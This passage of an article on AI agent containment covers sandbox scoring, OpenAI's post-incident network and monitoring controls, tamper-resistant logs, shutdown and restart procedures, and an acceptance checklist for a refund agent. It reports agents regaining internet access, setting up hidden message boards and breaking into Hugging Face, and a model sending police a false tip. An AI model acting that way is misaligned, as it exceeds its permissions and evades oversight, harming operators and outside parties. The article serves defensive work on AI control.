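The scheme has hardly been validated, and its author describes it as version 1.0, pending community review. According to Coder's chief executive, nearly all the scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which contains the scoring instructions, warns that a score is not a security audit. It also describes a program that checks the layers from inside a sandbox, but the program can't detect logs kept outside and can mistake some virtual machines for unprotected computers. Neither the scheme nor the TechRadar article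 offers evidence that sandboxes with higher scores have fewer escapes or smaller losses.

Its rule for data theft also looks too generous. The rule treats the threat as addressed if files, network and credentials each score at least 2 for strength. Coder's chief executive estimated from public accounts that OpenAI's network boundary in July was a 2, and that boundary failed. The rule also doesn't account for how fine-grained a filter is, so a filter could meet the threshold and still let files out through an approved address, as happened with Claude Cowork.

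The seven layers are still a useful list of things to ask a supplier about, but they don't measure how much money an agent is allowed to spend. Coder's chief executive also points out that the scheme doesn't score what happens after containment fails, or how quickly an alert reaches a person.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI now builds its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. The package service failed this criterion because it had its own internet access. The announcement includes no test results for the new controls, but the criterion is easy to test by taking full control of one component at a time and recording what it can reach, much as DARPA's attackers started inside the helicopter's camera system.

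At the shop, the proxy that adds the model supplier's key would probably fail this criterion, because it needs an internet connection. A separate firewall that lets the proxy contact only the supplier would fix this. Someone who took over the proxy could still misuse the shop's account with the supplier, so meeting the criterion limits how far a failure spreads but doesn't make the first failure harmless. The criterion also doesn't cover two failures together, which are more likely if the proxy and the firewall run the same software.

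OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Previously, doubt might have led to more discussion. A new monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and uses about 20 per cent more computing power. If detection and review each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully automatic.

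OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might not detect a different kind of failure as early.

An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a package service outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

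### Records the agent can't change

Isolation makes an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic found with Claude Cowork that the virtual machine containing the agent also hides it from the owner's security software, and the same would be true on the shop's server.

Logs from inside the sandbox would help, but an agent that took control of the sandbox could alter them. The shop can rely more on logs from the order service, the payment program, the mailer and the proxy, which all run outside it. Each one records every request, the token that came with it and whether it granted the request. It immediately sends the record to a separate machine that accepts new entries but lets no other component change or delete old ones. The shop can then treat the agent's own explanation of what it did as a claim to check against these records.

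Refusals are worth recording too. Each sandbox has a token for one order, so if the order service refuses one sandbox's requests for 40 other orders in a minute, the boundary has held but something is wrong. These records can't show what happened inside the sandbox before the first request.

Slow detection is expensive. The Mitiga article in TechRadar says that one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. If bad refunds went undetected for that long, the shop's worst loss would rise from £10,000 to £360,000.

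The logs need their own protection because they contain customers' data and possibly hostile text. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the US agencies recommend treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. At the shop, the payment program should refuse refunds whenever it can't reach the log.

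### Stopping every copy

If the 40 refusals trigger an alert, the payment program should act first and stop paying, because all refunds pass through it and the agent can't restart it. The dispatcher then stops creating sandboxes and cancels every outstanding order token, and the mailer holds any replies still in its queue. Staff also replace the supplier's key and any other credential that an affected component could have read.

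Stopping only the suspect sandbox would leave other copies running with the same model and perhaps the same fault. The US agencies recommend shutting down the affected agents and pausing similar ones. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop also warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent connected to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

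Staff can replace credentials quickly only if they know which ones exist. Saul (2026), who runs an incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to prepare before an incident by listing every account, key and token their AI systems use and deciding what they can isolate without seriously disrupting the business.

The shop normally deletes each sandbox after use, which would destroy evidence. During an incident, staff should cut the suspect sandbox's network connection and save a copy of its disk and memory before deleting it.

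Some of these steps should be automatic. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Pausing refunds for a few hours annoys customers but does no lasting damage, so the shop can let an alert trigger the pause without human approval, even overnight. A person can decide later whether to restart refunds.

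### Restarting after an incident

OpenAI's repair of its package service in early July was incomplete. Staff blocked a known route to extra privileges, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up another message board. Staff had fixed the faults they knew about but hadn't understood that agents were using the service to communicate.

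Before a restart, the US agencies want developers to rebuild affected systems from versions they have verified. Developers should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown mechanism all work, and replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it. The same model may behave differently the next time, so they should replay the recorded requests rather than rerun the agent. This tests only the route the agent took, so they should also rerun the whole test plan. A named senior person then records and accepts the remaining risk.

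### An acceptance checklist for the refund agent

AI Engineer, a trade site, suggests writing isolation requirements as specific claims and naming the evidence needed for each. The checklist below does this for the shop. The agent shouldn't handle real customers until every row passes. If a row fails, testing starts again from the first row once the fault is fixed.

| Claim | Test | Evidence to keep |
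|---|---|---|
| The agent can read only the order on its token | Request that order and another customer's | One success and one refusal in the order service's log |
| No refund exceeds £200 or the amount paid | Request amounts at each limit and a penny above | The test account's statement |
| All copies share the £5,000 daily limit | Set the counter to £4,000, then have ten copies request £200 each at once | The ledger total, matched to the statement |
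| Each token pays once and expires | Reuse a token, then try one after an hour | Both refusals |
| Refunds stop without a review | Leave the ledger unsigned for 48 hours | Refusals after the deadline |
| The sandbox reaches only approved services, functions and accounts | Try one approved and one forbidden use of each service | Firewall and proxy logs |
| The sandbox holds no keys or other customers' data | List everything a program inside can read | The list, signed by an engineer |
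| No text passes between customers | Search for a phrase placed in one sandbox | Search results from every shared service |
| Other programs treat the agent's output as plain text | Send harmless text that looks like a formula or command | The resulting emails, ledger entries and spreadsheet |
| Safety complaints bypass the agent | Send 50 differently worded emails about smoke, burning or injury | The fixed message sent to each customer |
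| One compromised component doesn't open the internet or another network | Give a tester control of each component in turn | A list of what each one reached |
| The agent can't alter the log, and refunds stop if the log fails | Attempt a change, then disconnect the log | Intact records and refused refunds |
| Staff can stop every copy and revoke every credential | Hold an unannounced drill outside office hours | The time each step took |
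| The agent restarts only after verification | Attempt a restart without approval | The refusal, then a signed approval with the new test results |
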